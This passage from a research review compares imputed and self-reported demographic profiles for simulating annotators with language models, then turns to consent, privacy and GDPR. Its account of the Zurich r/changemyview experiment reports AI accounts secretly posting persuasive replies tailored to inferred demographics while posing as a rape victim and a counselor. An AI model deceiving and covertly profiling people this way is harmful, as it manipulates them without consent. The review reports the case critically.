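No published study seems to have compared how well a model predicts the same annotators' labels from imputed and from self-reported demographic profiles. The closest studies predict survey answers or shopping behavior, or use people's history without imputing anything from it.

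### A commenter's disclosures and other comments

Henderson and colleagues used the AITA verdicts that Plepi and colleagues collected. They trained a classifier to predict annotators' verdicts on new posts, and varied which of each annotator's other forum comments they gave it. The F1 scores in the table give NTA and YTA equal weight.

| Comments given to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
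| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Five chosen at random | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Up to five containing demographic disclosures | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Five most similar to the post | 71.4 | 62.6 |

Always answering NTA would again give an accuracy of about 71%, which only the version in the last row reaches. But that strategy would give an F1 of only about 42, and every version of the classifier scores higher, so each had learned something about when people answer YTA.

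Comments with demographic disclosures raised F1 by 2.6 points compared with no comments. Five random comments raised it by 2.1 points, so most of that gain may come from having any of the annotator's comments. The five most similar comments raised it by 6.6 points.

An imputed profile would probably add even less than the 2.6 points, because the classifier received whole comments, chosen for their similarity to the post, not just an age and a gender. The disclosures were also more often general statements of identity, such as being an omnivore or happily married, than statements of age or gender.

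A person's similar past comments probably help predict their judgments because they come from the same forum. If a commenter once condemned someone for hiding an inheritance from a spouse, that is good evidence of how they would judge a secretive millionaire. Three quarters of the most similar comments contained none of the self-disclosures that the researchers searched for, so most of the useful information was not self-description.

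The paper's text describes the baseline with no comments as the worst, but in its table the baseline with all comments is slightly worse on both measures. Either way, adding only relevant comments worked better than adding all of them. Using ten to thirty similar comments also worked less well than using five.

### An annotator's earlier judgments

Henderson and colleagues trained their classifier on AITA verdicts, but a general-purpose language model might use people's history differently. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies. Depending on the task, they chose the more helpful or the more harmless reply, or answered "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators with 100 judgments each. The researchers drew examples for the prompt from 40 of each annotator's judgments and asked the models to predict the other 60.

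Some prompts also included interface logs, which recorded what the annotator clicked on and for how long. Others included an explanation that the annotator gave aloud while watching a replay of their session. The table shows the percentage of judgments that the models predicted correctly, averaged over four models and prompts with one to eight examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
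|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judgments | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Judgments and interface logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgments and explanations | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| All three | 46.9 | 51.0 |

On pairs that several annotators had judged, the annotator's own examples gave higher results (47.7% and 51.5%) than examples from other annotators (45.0% and 47.1%).

Adding interface logs made the predictions worse, but He and colleagues gave the models only raw lists of events. They suggest that summaries of these events, such as total reading time, might work better.

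The benefit of a person's history was modest. The models did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicted the annotator's own most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models matched that annotator about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. A model that followed the majority would have matched none of these judgments, so the history did give the models a little information about the individual. The study included no demographic profiles, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked better than the history.

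### Personas inferred from browsing

The most favorable result for inferred personas comes from online shopping. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used records of people shopping on Amazon that came with interviews and questionnaires. A language model guessed at the shopper's beliefs or preferences from each choice and the alternatives on the page, then combined these guesses into a persona.

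The researchers then asked models to predict 985 actions by 15 shoppers. The models always received the session so far, plus an inferred persona, a persona assembled from the interviews and questionnaires, or no persona. The table shows how often the models predicted the exact next action.

| Persona | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| From interviews and questionnaires | 8.8% | 17.1% |
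| Inferred from browsing | 11.8% | 25.7% |

The inferred persona did best with both models. According to the paper's text, both kinds of persona helped Opus on this measure, but the table shows that the interview-based persona made the predictions worse. For predicting the general type of action, such as a click or a scroll, the inferred persona was slightly worse than the interview-based one with Sonnet.

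Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that inferred personas describe shoppers better. Their inferred personas refer to specific shopping decisions, which are close to what the models had to predict, while the interview-based ones are abstract summaries. A fair test would use the same format for both. Format also matters for demographic profiles. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways of writing demographic prompts and notes that the choice among them can change a study's results significantly.

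A second possible problem is that the inferred personas contain information about the sessions that the models had to predict. The 15 shoppers had 90 sessions between them, an average of six each, and the researchers built the personas from an average of 6.3 sessions per person. They describe holding sessions back for a different test but not for this one.

The test with held-out sessions is more useful here because it compares personas with the records they were built from. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted which kinds of product 27 shoppers would look at. Its F1 score was 0.567 with personas built from earlier sessions. With the raw records of those sessions, its score was 0.498 for a simple prompt and 0.567 for a prompt to reason step by step. At least one of the model's top three guesses was right for all 27 shoppers with the personas, and for 24 with the raw records.

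A summary can therefore keep most of the information a model needs, at least for predicting shopping categories. But these summaries were far more detailed than a demographic profile, and each took about 622 calls to a language model and cost about $79.

### Imputed attributes against recorded ones

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, come closest to comparing imputed attributes with self-reported ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read a person's film reviews, purchases or survey answers, write a persona, and infer 11 demographic attributes with a confidence level for each. To simulate men, for example, they took the 30 personas Claude had most confidently labeled as men, asked a model to answer survey questions as each one, and averaged the answers.

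The comparisons used total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real group's. Personas built from film reviews and purchases did worse than a one-line prompt such as "You are Male" in seven of ten comparisons. On the General Social Survey (GSS), a large US survey, the distance was 16.9 points with film reviews, 16.3 with purchases and 15.1 with the one-line prompt. It was also 16.9 with no information about the group.

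The researchers then grouped survey-based personas by the respondents' recorded attributes instead of the inferred ones. The distance fell in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. The personas beat the one-line prompt in six of the 12 comparisons, up from one with inferred attributes. Part of this improvement may come from no longer selecting the people who were easiest for the model to label, who may be unusually stereotypical.

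In another test, Lee and colleagues built personas from 80% of the GSS questions and used them to predict answers to the rest. The table shows the average distance over three ways of dividing the questions.

| Information given to the model | Distance from the real group |
|---|---|
| Persona from survey answers, imputed attributes | 16.3 |
| Persona from survey answers, recorded attributes | 13.4 |
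| One demographic attribute, no persona | 14.9 |

For all three divisions, knowing how people had answered most of the survey was less useful than knowing a single correct attribute when the researchers had to impute the demographics, but more useful when they didn't. This is good evidence that imputation errors do substantial harm, but it concerns groups' survey answers, not individual annotators' judgments.

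The paper scores the imputed attributes in two ways, one of which is accuracy by the model's stated confidence. Across three survey datasets, high-confidence attributes were right 73–84% of the time, compared with 32–43% for medium- and low-confidence ones.

The other set covers only the 30 people chosen to represent each group, and gives the share who belonged to it. This is close to the positive predictive value, averaged over groups. It was 55% for the GSS and 40% and 46% for the other two surveys, so about half of the people chosen to represent a group belonged to a different one. For sex in the GSS it was 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. These scores may be lower because some groups had fewer than 30 confident matches and had to be filled with doubtful ones. Neither set covers film reviews or purchases, so the study doesn't show how well those traces reveal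 demographics.

### When the profile belongs to someone else

A wrongly imputed profile describes a different person. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) show the effect of this error by deliberately giving models other people's profiles. The models answered questions from two US surveys in place of real respondents. Every prompt contained eight of the respondent's earlier answers. Some also contained the respondent's own demographic record, and others a randomly chosen respondent's record.

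Even the correct profile hardly helped models predict individual answers. It lowered the squared error of the median open-weight model by 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. The reduction was about twice as large for two closed models, GPT-4.1 and the more recent GPT-6.1 Terra.

The correct profile mattered more for differences between groups. The first survey, run by the Pew Research Center, had 1,281 clear differences between pairs of demographic groups. The median model reproduced 23% of them from earlier answers alone, 42% with the respondent's own profile, and 12% with someone else's. Imputed profiles are right for some people and wrong for others, so a model using them should usually reproduce between 12% and 42% of the differences. If enough of the profiles are wrong, the researcher would do better using earlier answers alone.

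A researcher who has only imputed labels might never notice this problem. When Wang and colleagues grouped the answers produced with random profiles by the profile in the prompt instead of by the respondents' real attributes, the models appeared to reproduce 36% of the differences. For example, respondents with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. The simulated gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped answers by the income in the prompt, and 2 points when they grouped them by actual income.

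Researchers often validate a simulation by checking that it reproduces known group differences. A simulation that uses imputed labels can pass this check even if the labels are random, because the model responds to a label whether or not it is true.

When the prompt contained no earlier answers, adding either the respondent's own profile or a random stranger's brought the overall distribution of answers 8 to 10 points closer to the real one. This supports the suspicion in the last section that profiles can improve population estimates just by making the simulated people more varied.

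The type of question also matters. With correct profiles, the median model reproduced 76% of group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes, which are much closer to AITA verdicts.

### Attributes that models invent

Imputation can also fail because the traces don't indicate a person's demographics and the model supplies them anyway. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving five language models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire. They asked each model to describe a person who fitted the answers, including the person's gender, race, religion and politics.

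GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 generated very different populations from the same answers, and a researcher who used these attributes as data would be studying the model's stereotypes. GPT-4o made 26% of the people women and 99% White, while GPT-3.5 made 91% women. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and nonconformity, the share of people GPT-4o made non-binary rose from 29% to 89%.

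Amidei and colleagues required the model to give an answer for every attribute. Allowing it to answer "unknown" should help, but doesn't solve the problem, because the model that Hou and colleagues used on AITA posts had that option and still sometimes guessed.

Models have more opportunity to invent details when they produce fuller personas. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims about the user lacked adequate support in those facts. On average, 31% of claims were inventions and 10.5% were stereotypes. The rate ranged from 27% for choosing a gift to 59% for describing the apartment. These tasks invite imagination, so a model told to stick to the evidence would probably invent less.

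Checking whether a persona is plausible doesn't catch these errors. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked models why someone might prefer one of two chatbot replies. They told the models to infer needs and interests but not attributes such as race, to limit stereotyping. GPT-4o judged that 91% of the best open-weight model's personas fitted the intended preference. But that model's success rate was only 6 percentage points lower when it explained a preference for the less popular reply. If a model can easily describe a plausible person behind either choice, a convincing persona is weak evidence about the annotator who made the choice.

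Considering several interpretations of a person's activity can reduce errors in an imputed profile. When Chen and colleagues had a model estimate shoppers' personality from a single inferred persona, its average error was 0.945 on a five-point scale. Assigning everyone the published population average would have given an error of 0.836. The researchers attribute the larger error to stereotypes, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Combining seven interpretations and moving uncertain estimates toward the population average reduced the error to 0.762.

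Researchers can also record how uncertain they are about inferred demographics. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating surveys, has 34,907 backstories with demographics inferred by a language model. It stores a probability for each demographic category, so one backstory can count partly toward several groups. Its documentation includes a warning that nobody self-reported these attributes.

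### What wrong profiles do to a simulated gap

Occhipinti and colleagues published average shifts that can illustrate how imputation errors combine with a model's own errors. On average, a Black annotator's profile raised the models' offensiveness ratings by 0.080, and a White annotator's profile lowered them by 0.026. The simulated gap between the two groups was therefore 0.106, compared with a real gap of 0.070.

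Suppose a researcher imputes race for two equally large groups, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75. If both groups rate the same texts, the average shifts for their true members are

Black annotators: 0.75 × 0.080 + 0.25 × (−0.026) = 0.0535

White annotators: 0.25 × 0.080 + 0.75 × (−0.026) = 0.0005

The simulated gap between the true groups is then only 0.053. But if the researcher sorts the simulated annotators by their imputed labels, the gap is still 0.106, because the model responds only to the profile. The gap would be the same even if the researcher had assigned the profiles at random.

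In this example, imputation errors bring the simulation closer to reality. With correct labels, the model overestimates the gap between the true groups by 0.036. The wrong labels shrink the gap, leaving it 0.017 too small. The table shows the same calculation for the models' ratings on the other two tasks.

| Black minus White | Real gap | Simulated gap, correct profiles | Simulated gap, imputed profiles |
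|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.053 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.024 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.024 |

Imputation makes the simulated gap for intimacy, which was almost exactly right, much too small. It also shrinks the gap for politeness but leaves it in the wrong direction. A researcher can't count on the errors canceling without knowing how much the model exaggerates, and measuring that requires judgments from people whose race the researcher knows.

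Real predictors of race may also be much worse than this one. From single posts, Claude recognized 17% of Black authors and 96% of White authors. With those rates and only these two groups, the simulated gap in offensiveness would shrink almost to zero, at 0.014.

### An experiment with six arms

A decisive experiment would need annotators who had reported their demographics, agreed to share their online activity, and judged the same kind of text. For each annotator, the researcher would ask a model to predict the same judgments under six conditions, or arms:

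1. No profile.
2. The annotator's self-reported profile.
3. A profile imputed from the annotator's activity.
4. A shuffled profile, which is another annotator's self-reported one.
5. A placebo profile, with details such as a zodiac sign and a house number.
6. The raw history from which the researcher imputed the profile in the third arm.

Each comparison between arms would answer a different question.

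| If this arm does better | than this one | then |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | No profile | adding irrelevant text improves predictions |
| Self-reported | Placebo | demographic content helps |
| Self-reported | Shuffled | the profile has to belong to the annotator |
| Self-reported | Imputed | imputation errors are costly |
| Imputed | No profile and placebo | the imputed profile is worth adding |
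| Imputed | Shuffled | the imputed attributes are more useful than random ones |
| Raw history | Imputed | reducing the history to attributes loses useful information |

The imputed profile could also predict annotators' judgments better than the self-reported one if mislabeled annotators judge like the group they are wrongly placed in. Better prediction in that case would not be evidence that the imputation was right.

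Wang and colleagues ran much of this experiment on survey answers, but without the imputed and placebo arms. Lee and colleagues compared imputed attributes with recorded ones and did not include shuffled or placebo profiles.

The four arms with profiles should use the same wording and the same number of attributes. The history should include only activity from before the judgments, so that it can't reveal the answers. The researcher should also try another annotator's history, as He and colleagues did with examples, to check that any benefit depends on the history being the annotator's own.

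A profile can help predict group differences while doing little for individuals, so the researcher should score the predictions at both levels. For individuals, the researcher should compare the score with those from two simple rules, always giving the most common answer overall and always giving the annotator's own most common answer. For groups, the researcher should compare real and simulated gaps between self-reported groups in every arm. Grouping by the label in the prompt would repeat the mistake that made random profiles look successful.

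The experiment would have to be fairly large because correct profiles improve individual predictions so little. Suppose that on 10% of judgments only one of the two arms is right, and that one arm is 1 percentage point more accurate overall. The researcher would need about 7,800 judgments, such as 20 from each of 390 annotators, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The real number would probably be higher because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

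## Consent and harm to the people profiled

The experiment proposed in the last section would need annotators who had agreed to share their online activity. Studies of AITA generally don't get such agreement. Plepi and colleagues, for example, searched seven and a half years of Reddit comments by 13,000 people for statements of age and gender. Some researchers defend this practice and others reject it, usually in a few sentences at the end of a paper.

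### What researchers say about consent

Cinus and colleagues describe self-declarations such as "I'm a democrat" as "consented data", because users chose to disclose them. In their ethics statement, they add that users were "fully aware" that anyone could read their posts, since the subreddits have thousands of subscribers and no passwords. They conclude that the research did not require informed consent.

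This claim about awareness doesn't seem to come from asking users. It may be a stock sentence, since *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021), an earlier Reddit study, has almost the same one. By contrast, *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) states that Reddit users typically don't know about research that uses their data, and *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, makes a similar point about social media in general. Both claims could be true, because people can know that strangers read their posts without ever thinking of researchers, but in that case their awareness isn't consent to research.

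Consent also covers fewer people than the term "consented data" suggests. Cinus and colleagues trained predictors on self-declarations, but the purpose of such predictors is to label people who have declared nothing. Someone who wrote "I'm a democrat" at least chose to tell strangers their party, while someone labeled a Democrat because of the subreddits they use made no such choice.

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) declined to infer demographics because such attributes are sensitive, and instead used a dataset in which annotators had reported their own. They add that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and can violate their privacy. Their results support the point about relevance, since demographics didn't improve predictions once a model had learned from a person's labels. But they could easily decline because another team had already surveyed the annotators. A researcher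 who has only AITA's verdicts and also declines to infer demographics can't compare men with women.

Plepi and colleagues, who infer demographics, suggest that anyone who deploys such methods should tell end-users how the system uses their data and let them opt out of automated decisions based on the inferences. This would protect the users of a future product, but the suggestion doesn't cover the annotators whose comments trained the models. Not stating their gender wouldn't have protected those annotators either, because the models predicted the verdicts of people who had never stated it about as accurately as everyone else's.

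### Information and its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a test of these positions. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information, so using public information can still violate privacy. Patients, for example, expect their doctor to send their test results to a specialist but not to their employer. The theory describes each flow by whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves. The table applies the theory to the commenter who once wrote "I (32F)".

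| Part of the flow | When she asks for advice | When a researcher profiles her |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Hers | Hers |
| Sender | She is | A program that copies her post from an archive |
| Recipients | People who read the thread | Researchers, and anyone who later gets the dataset |
| Kind of information | Her age and gender, as part of a story | Her age and gender, linked to her verdicts on other people |
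| Terms | Readers use it to advise her | Researchers use it to compare, weight or simulate groups |

The argument from Cinus and colleagues concerns only who could read the post, not the new link between her gender and her verdicts or the new purpose. Inferring an attribute she never stated is even harder to justify this way, because the predictor creates the information and she never shared it in any setting.

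Using self-reports, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, fits the theory best because the annotators gave researchers their demographic information for research. The notice and choice that Plepi and colleagues recommend would also improve the terms of the information flow, but only if researchers offered them to the annotators as well as to end-users.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity allows a flow of information that breaks existing norms if it serves the values of the setting better than the old practice did. AITA's members come for fair verdicts, so they might welcome a study of whether the forum judges men more harshly, but they seem less likely to welcome simulated versions of themselves. A researcher who relies on this argument should find out what members think.

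### What users expect

In 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought that researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers also depended on what a study was about and who was running it.

*Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) reports that participants judged a third of their publicly available data inappropriate to share with researchers. This figure is a proportion of the data, so it doesn't mean that a third of users object to research. The same person might share a film review with researchers but withhold a complaint about their mother, so someone who agrees to a study hasn't necessarily agreed to a search of their entire history, which demographic inference often involves.

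Surveys like these probably understate objections, because people who dislike research are less likely to respond. The surveys also concern posts that people wrote, and users might feel differently about attributes that a program guessed.

Researchers rarely discuss such expectations in their papers. *Contextual Consent* (2017) cites an estimate that about 5% of studies using social media data describe how they obtained consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review, which found that 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", the name for a US research ethics committee. The same article reports that researchers retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after it distressed the community they had studied, although they had ethical approval.

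### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

The best-documented reaction to profiling on Reddit comes from r/changemyview, a community of almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies to test how persuasive they were.

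The team's draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that it randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the personalized treatment, the procedure was as follows:

1. A language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
2. Language models used these attributes and the post to write 16 possible replies.
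3. Another model chose the best one in a knockout tournament.
4. An account that posed as an ordinary user posted the winner after a delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The generic treatment used only the post, without the inference. The third treatment used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

Personalized replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, the third treatment 9.0%, and human users 2.7%. The 1.2-percentage-point gap between personalized and generic replies has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people made the replies more persuasive. The draft also doesn't report how often the inferred attributes were right.

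The team replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478 because it discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum. Any of those posters who were in the personalized group had still been profiled.

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university gives a more qualified account in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization, and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the team told nobody on the forum until it had finished collecting data.

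The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) add in *META* that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the research team switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. If so, the committee never reviewed the profiling.

The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators say they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologize publicly, review the approval and advise against publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised to coordinate with communities before future experiments. But it said it couldn't prevent publication, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were "minimal". It also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the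 experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the team's accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers first argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, then apologized and decided not to publish.

A low-risk study still raises the question of consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argues that researchers have to inform participants even of low risks, because people who take part in a study are providing a service.

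Much of the criticism of the Reddit experiment concerned deception by its AI accounts, which had claimed to be a rape victim and a counselor for abuse survivors, among others. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator says the forum is happy to give researchers data, but objects that this team hadn't asked first and was manipulating members "rather than simply observing data". Researchers who download old AITA verdicts don't deceive anyone, and their work is acceptable under the moderator's distinction between manipulating members and observing data.

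But the moderators also complained that the AI had targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for", using details collected from across Reddit. Researchers who infer AITA commenters' demographics also have a program read people's histories and record their age and gender. They don't use the results to persuade anyone, which makes the inference less harmful, but the people profiled haven't agreed to it in either case.

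*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI-written comments, suggests that rules based on individual consent may miss harm to communities, and that future guidelines may need to include consulting those communities. Profiling alone could cause such harm. If AITA's members learned that researchers were collecting every self-description like "32F", some might stop mentioning their age and gender, and they would get worse advice.

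### Paid crowd workers

Paid annotators know that someone will use their judgments, but they still risk being identified. Crowdsourcing platforms give each worker an ID, which researchers may publish so that others can connect labels by the same person. In 2013, Matthew Lease and colleagues showed that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, matched the workers' Amazon accounts. Anyone with an ID could look up the worker's public Amazon profile, which might show a name, product reviews or a wish list.

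A worker's ID can reveal information about them even if it never leads to their name. If two datasets use the same IDs, anyone with both can combine a worker's politics from one with their health from the other. Researchers can prevent this by assigning new random IDs in every dataset, although a rare combination of attributes can still link a worker's records.

Models trained on individual workers' labels raise a similar privacy concern because, as Orlikowski and colleagues note, these models try to capture each person's preferences. They suggest that including more annotators could reduce the risk, and their own model had 5,002, compared with 18 and 82 in earlier work. But they add that reducing the risk also requires combining the individual predictions effectively, which they did not study.

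Workers' dependence on the platform also makes their consent less free. On Mechanical Turk, whoever sets a task can reject the work and refuse to pay, and workers with many rejections lose access to other tasks. Someone who would rather not state their age may therefore give it anyway. If a researcher instead estimates age from cursor movements, workers have no question to leave blank and can avoid the inference only by giving up the task.

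### What can go wrong for the people profiled

A correct inference can expose something a person has kept from an employer or family member. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that others could use methods like theirs to target people for advertising or surveillance. Even ordinary demographics can be harmful when combined with other information. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of people who said they had bipolar disorder, lists assigning age, country and gender among its ethical concerns. Each of these details narrows down who a person with a stated diagnosis might be. Deleting a post may not help, since deleted comments can remain in archived datasets, as *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* notes.

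A wrong inference attributes a person's judgments to a group they don't belong to. How often this happens with gender depends on the method. Search patterns for stated gender were wrong for 6% of the users whom Welch and colleagues checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessing from single posts on X, failed to give the right gender 31% of the time. Plepi and colleagues assigned a gender to 5,672 annotators, so even a 6% error rate would misgender about 340 people. These people would probably never find out, so they wouldn't feel insulted, but they also couldn't correct the error.

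People who don't fit the available categories are left out of the results or put in the wrong group. Cinus and colleagues concede that using only two genders and two parties might make minorities less visible, and say they had too little data to do otherwise. In the sample used by Orlikowski and colleagues, annotators described themselves, and 23 of the 5,002 identified as non-binary. That was too few for precise results, but readers can see that these people took part.

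Finally, simulated members of a group can take the place of real ones. One of the Zurich team's accounts posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and people who argued with it may have formed false beliefs about what Black men think. Simulated annotators can mislead in the same way, because their answers may look like a group's views. Occhipinti and colleagues found that giving instruction-tuned models a Black woman's profile moved their ratings of offensive comments further from Black women's own. A company that used those models to set its moderation rules could claim to have consulted Black women without asking any. Better inference wouldn't prevent this, because it could also happen with self-reported profiles.

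### When nobody measures

Refusing to infer demographics may avoid these harms, but it can also leave discrimination hidden. Elzayn and colleagues, for example, had to estimate taxpayers' race to show that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The people profiled in that study stood to benefit from it as a group, although the researchers did not ask for their consent.

The same reasoning applies to annotation, where a researcher who knows nothing about the annotators can't tell whose views a majority vote has left out. Plepi and colleagues cite evidence that such a vote can leave out the views of older crowd workers, among others.

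The case for audits supports only limited profiling. An audit measures differences between groups, so it doesn't need a persona for any particular commenter, and the researcher can delete individual labels after the calculation. It does need an accurate predictor, because wrong labels can hide the gap it is meant to measure. The tax researchers could also check their estimates against self-reported race, which most researchers who study forum users can't do.

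### Less intrusive options

Researchers can ask annotators directly about their demographics and let them decline to answer. The table shows how many of the 5,002 annotators in the sample used by Orlikowski and colleagues are recorded as "Prefer not to say". These counts overstate how many declined, because the researchers also put some people who gave conflicting answers in this category.

| Attribute | "Prefer not to say" | Share of annotators |
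|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 346 | 6.9% |
| Gender | 412 | 8.2% |
| Age | 568 | 11.4% |
| Education | 647 | 12.9% |

At least 87% of annotators gave a usable answer to each question. Those who declined to answer still contributed labels, so the researchers lost only the demographic information those annotators withheld. Imputing the missing answers would have overruled people who had explicitly refused to give them.

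Asking commenters for their demographics is harder on AITA, where many would not reply. Researchers could start by asking moderators for permission, as *It's Always a Losing Game* did before advertising for interviewees on subreddits. It also told the moderators that it intended to share its findings with their communities, and several expressed interest. Researchers who did the same could recruit commenters willing to report their demographics, though these would still be a selected group.

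Broad categories make people harder to single out. Leaving aside "Prefer not to say", the same sample has four categories for gender, four for sexual orientation, six for age and nine for education. That makes 864 possible combinations, with about six people in each on average, though in practice many people would be alone in theirs. Using two categories each for age and education would leave 64 combinations, with about 78 people in each on average, but it would hide differences within the broad groups. Merging the categories for gender or sexual orientation would also protect people, but it would erase small groups, so it makes sense to merge ages and levels of education first.

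Group-level estimates do not require publishing a label for any individual. Cinus and colleagues recommend quantification as a privacy-conscious alternative when a researcher needs only a group's share. But their method still scores every user before adding up the scores, so it protects people from readers of the study but not from the researcher or anyone else who obtains the scores. Deleting the scores afterwards would reduce that risk. Very small groups also need care, because reporting that all three non-binary commenters on a thread condemned the poster reveals how each of them voted.

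Researchers who need individual labels can at least keep them private. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of how parents and teenagers discuss AI companions on Reddit, plans to release the IDs of the posts it analyzed but not the labels a language model assigned to them, because publishing the labels would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. This protection is limited because the study will also release its code, which someone with access to the posts and a language model could use to produce similar labels.

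## What data protection law and platform rules allow

Suppose a team at an EU university downloads the Reddit histories of 13,000 AITA commenters, infers their gender, politics and sexual orientation, and publishes these labels with each commenter's verdicts and other comments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the whole project, even if most of the commenters are American, because it covers organizations established in the EU regardless of where the people in their data live.

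### Pseudonymous histories as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on both parts of this definition in a 2025 case about a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It then sent some to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymized form, meaning nobody could link a comment to its author without additional information.

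According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that opinions are necessarily linked to the person who holds them. An AITA verdict is an opinion, so it is presumably linked to the commenter. The Court also held that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them. They may not be for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people behind the data.

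The second point is unlikely to help the Reddit team. Replacing usernames with random codes does little if the comments keep their original wording, because anyone can search for a sentence and find the account, which may mention a town, an employer or a divorce elsewhere. Even without the comments, a table listing 20 of a user's verdicts and the threads they came from could identify the account, because probably no other Reddit account matches all of them. Some throwaway accounts may be anonymous, but the team can't reliably tell which ones.

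### Guesses as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. They do not include age or gender. Researchers therefore need a legal basis under Article 6 to infer an annotator's gender. To infer political opinions or sexual orientation, they also need an Article 9 exception.

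The team can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that it only guessed. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission to publish the declarations online. A Lithuanian court asked whether Article 9 applied to declarations from which readers could work out someone's politics or sexual orientation. The Court of Justice decided that it did, since a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation by simple deduction. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling means that Article 9 covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information.

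This affects even a project that infers only gender. If a commenter writes "my husband" and the team labels the commenter a man, the two together reveal the commenter's sexual orientation, much as the partner's name did in the Lithuanian case.

The Court went further in 2023 in C-252/21, a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over data that Meta collected from other websites and apps. Three of its findings bear on imputation:

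- Visiting a website or app that relates to a special category can itself produce sensitive data. Commenting in a subreddit for gay men or for Republicans seems closely comparable.
- Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the organization was trying to obtain it.
- If an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

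In 2024 the Court added, in a case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23), that orders for medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. So the team couldn't defend its labels by saying that its predictor is often wrong. A borderline case is a probability of 0.55 that the team stores only long enough to estimate a group's share. No judgment seems to have settled whether such a score reveals anything about the annotator.

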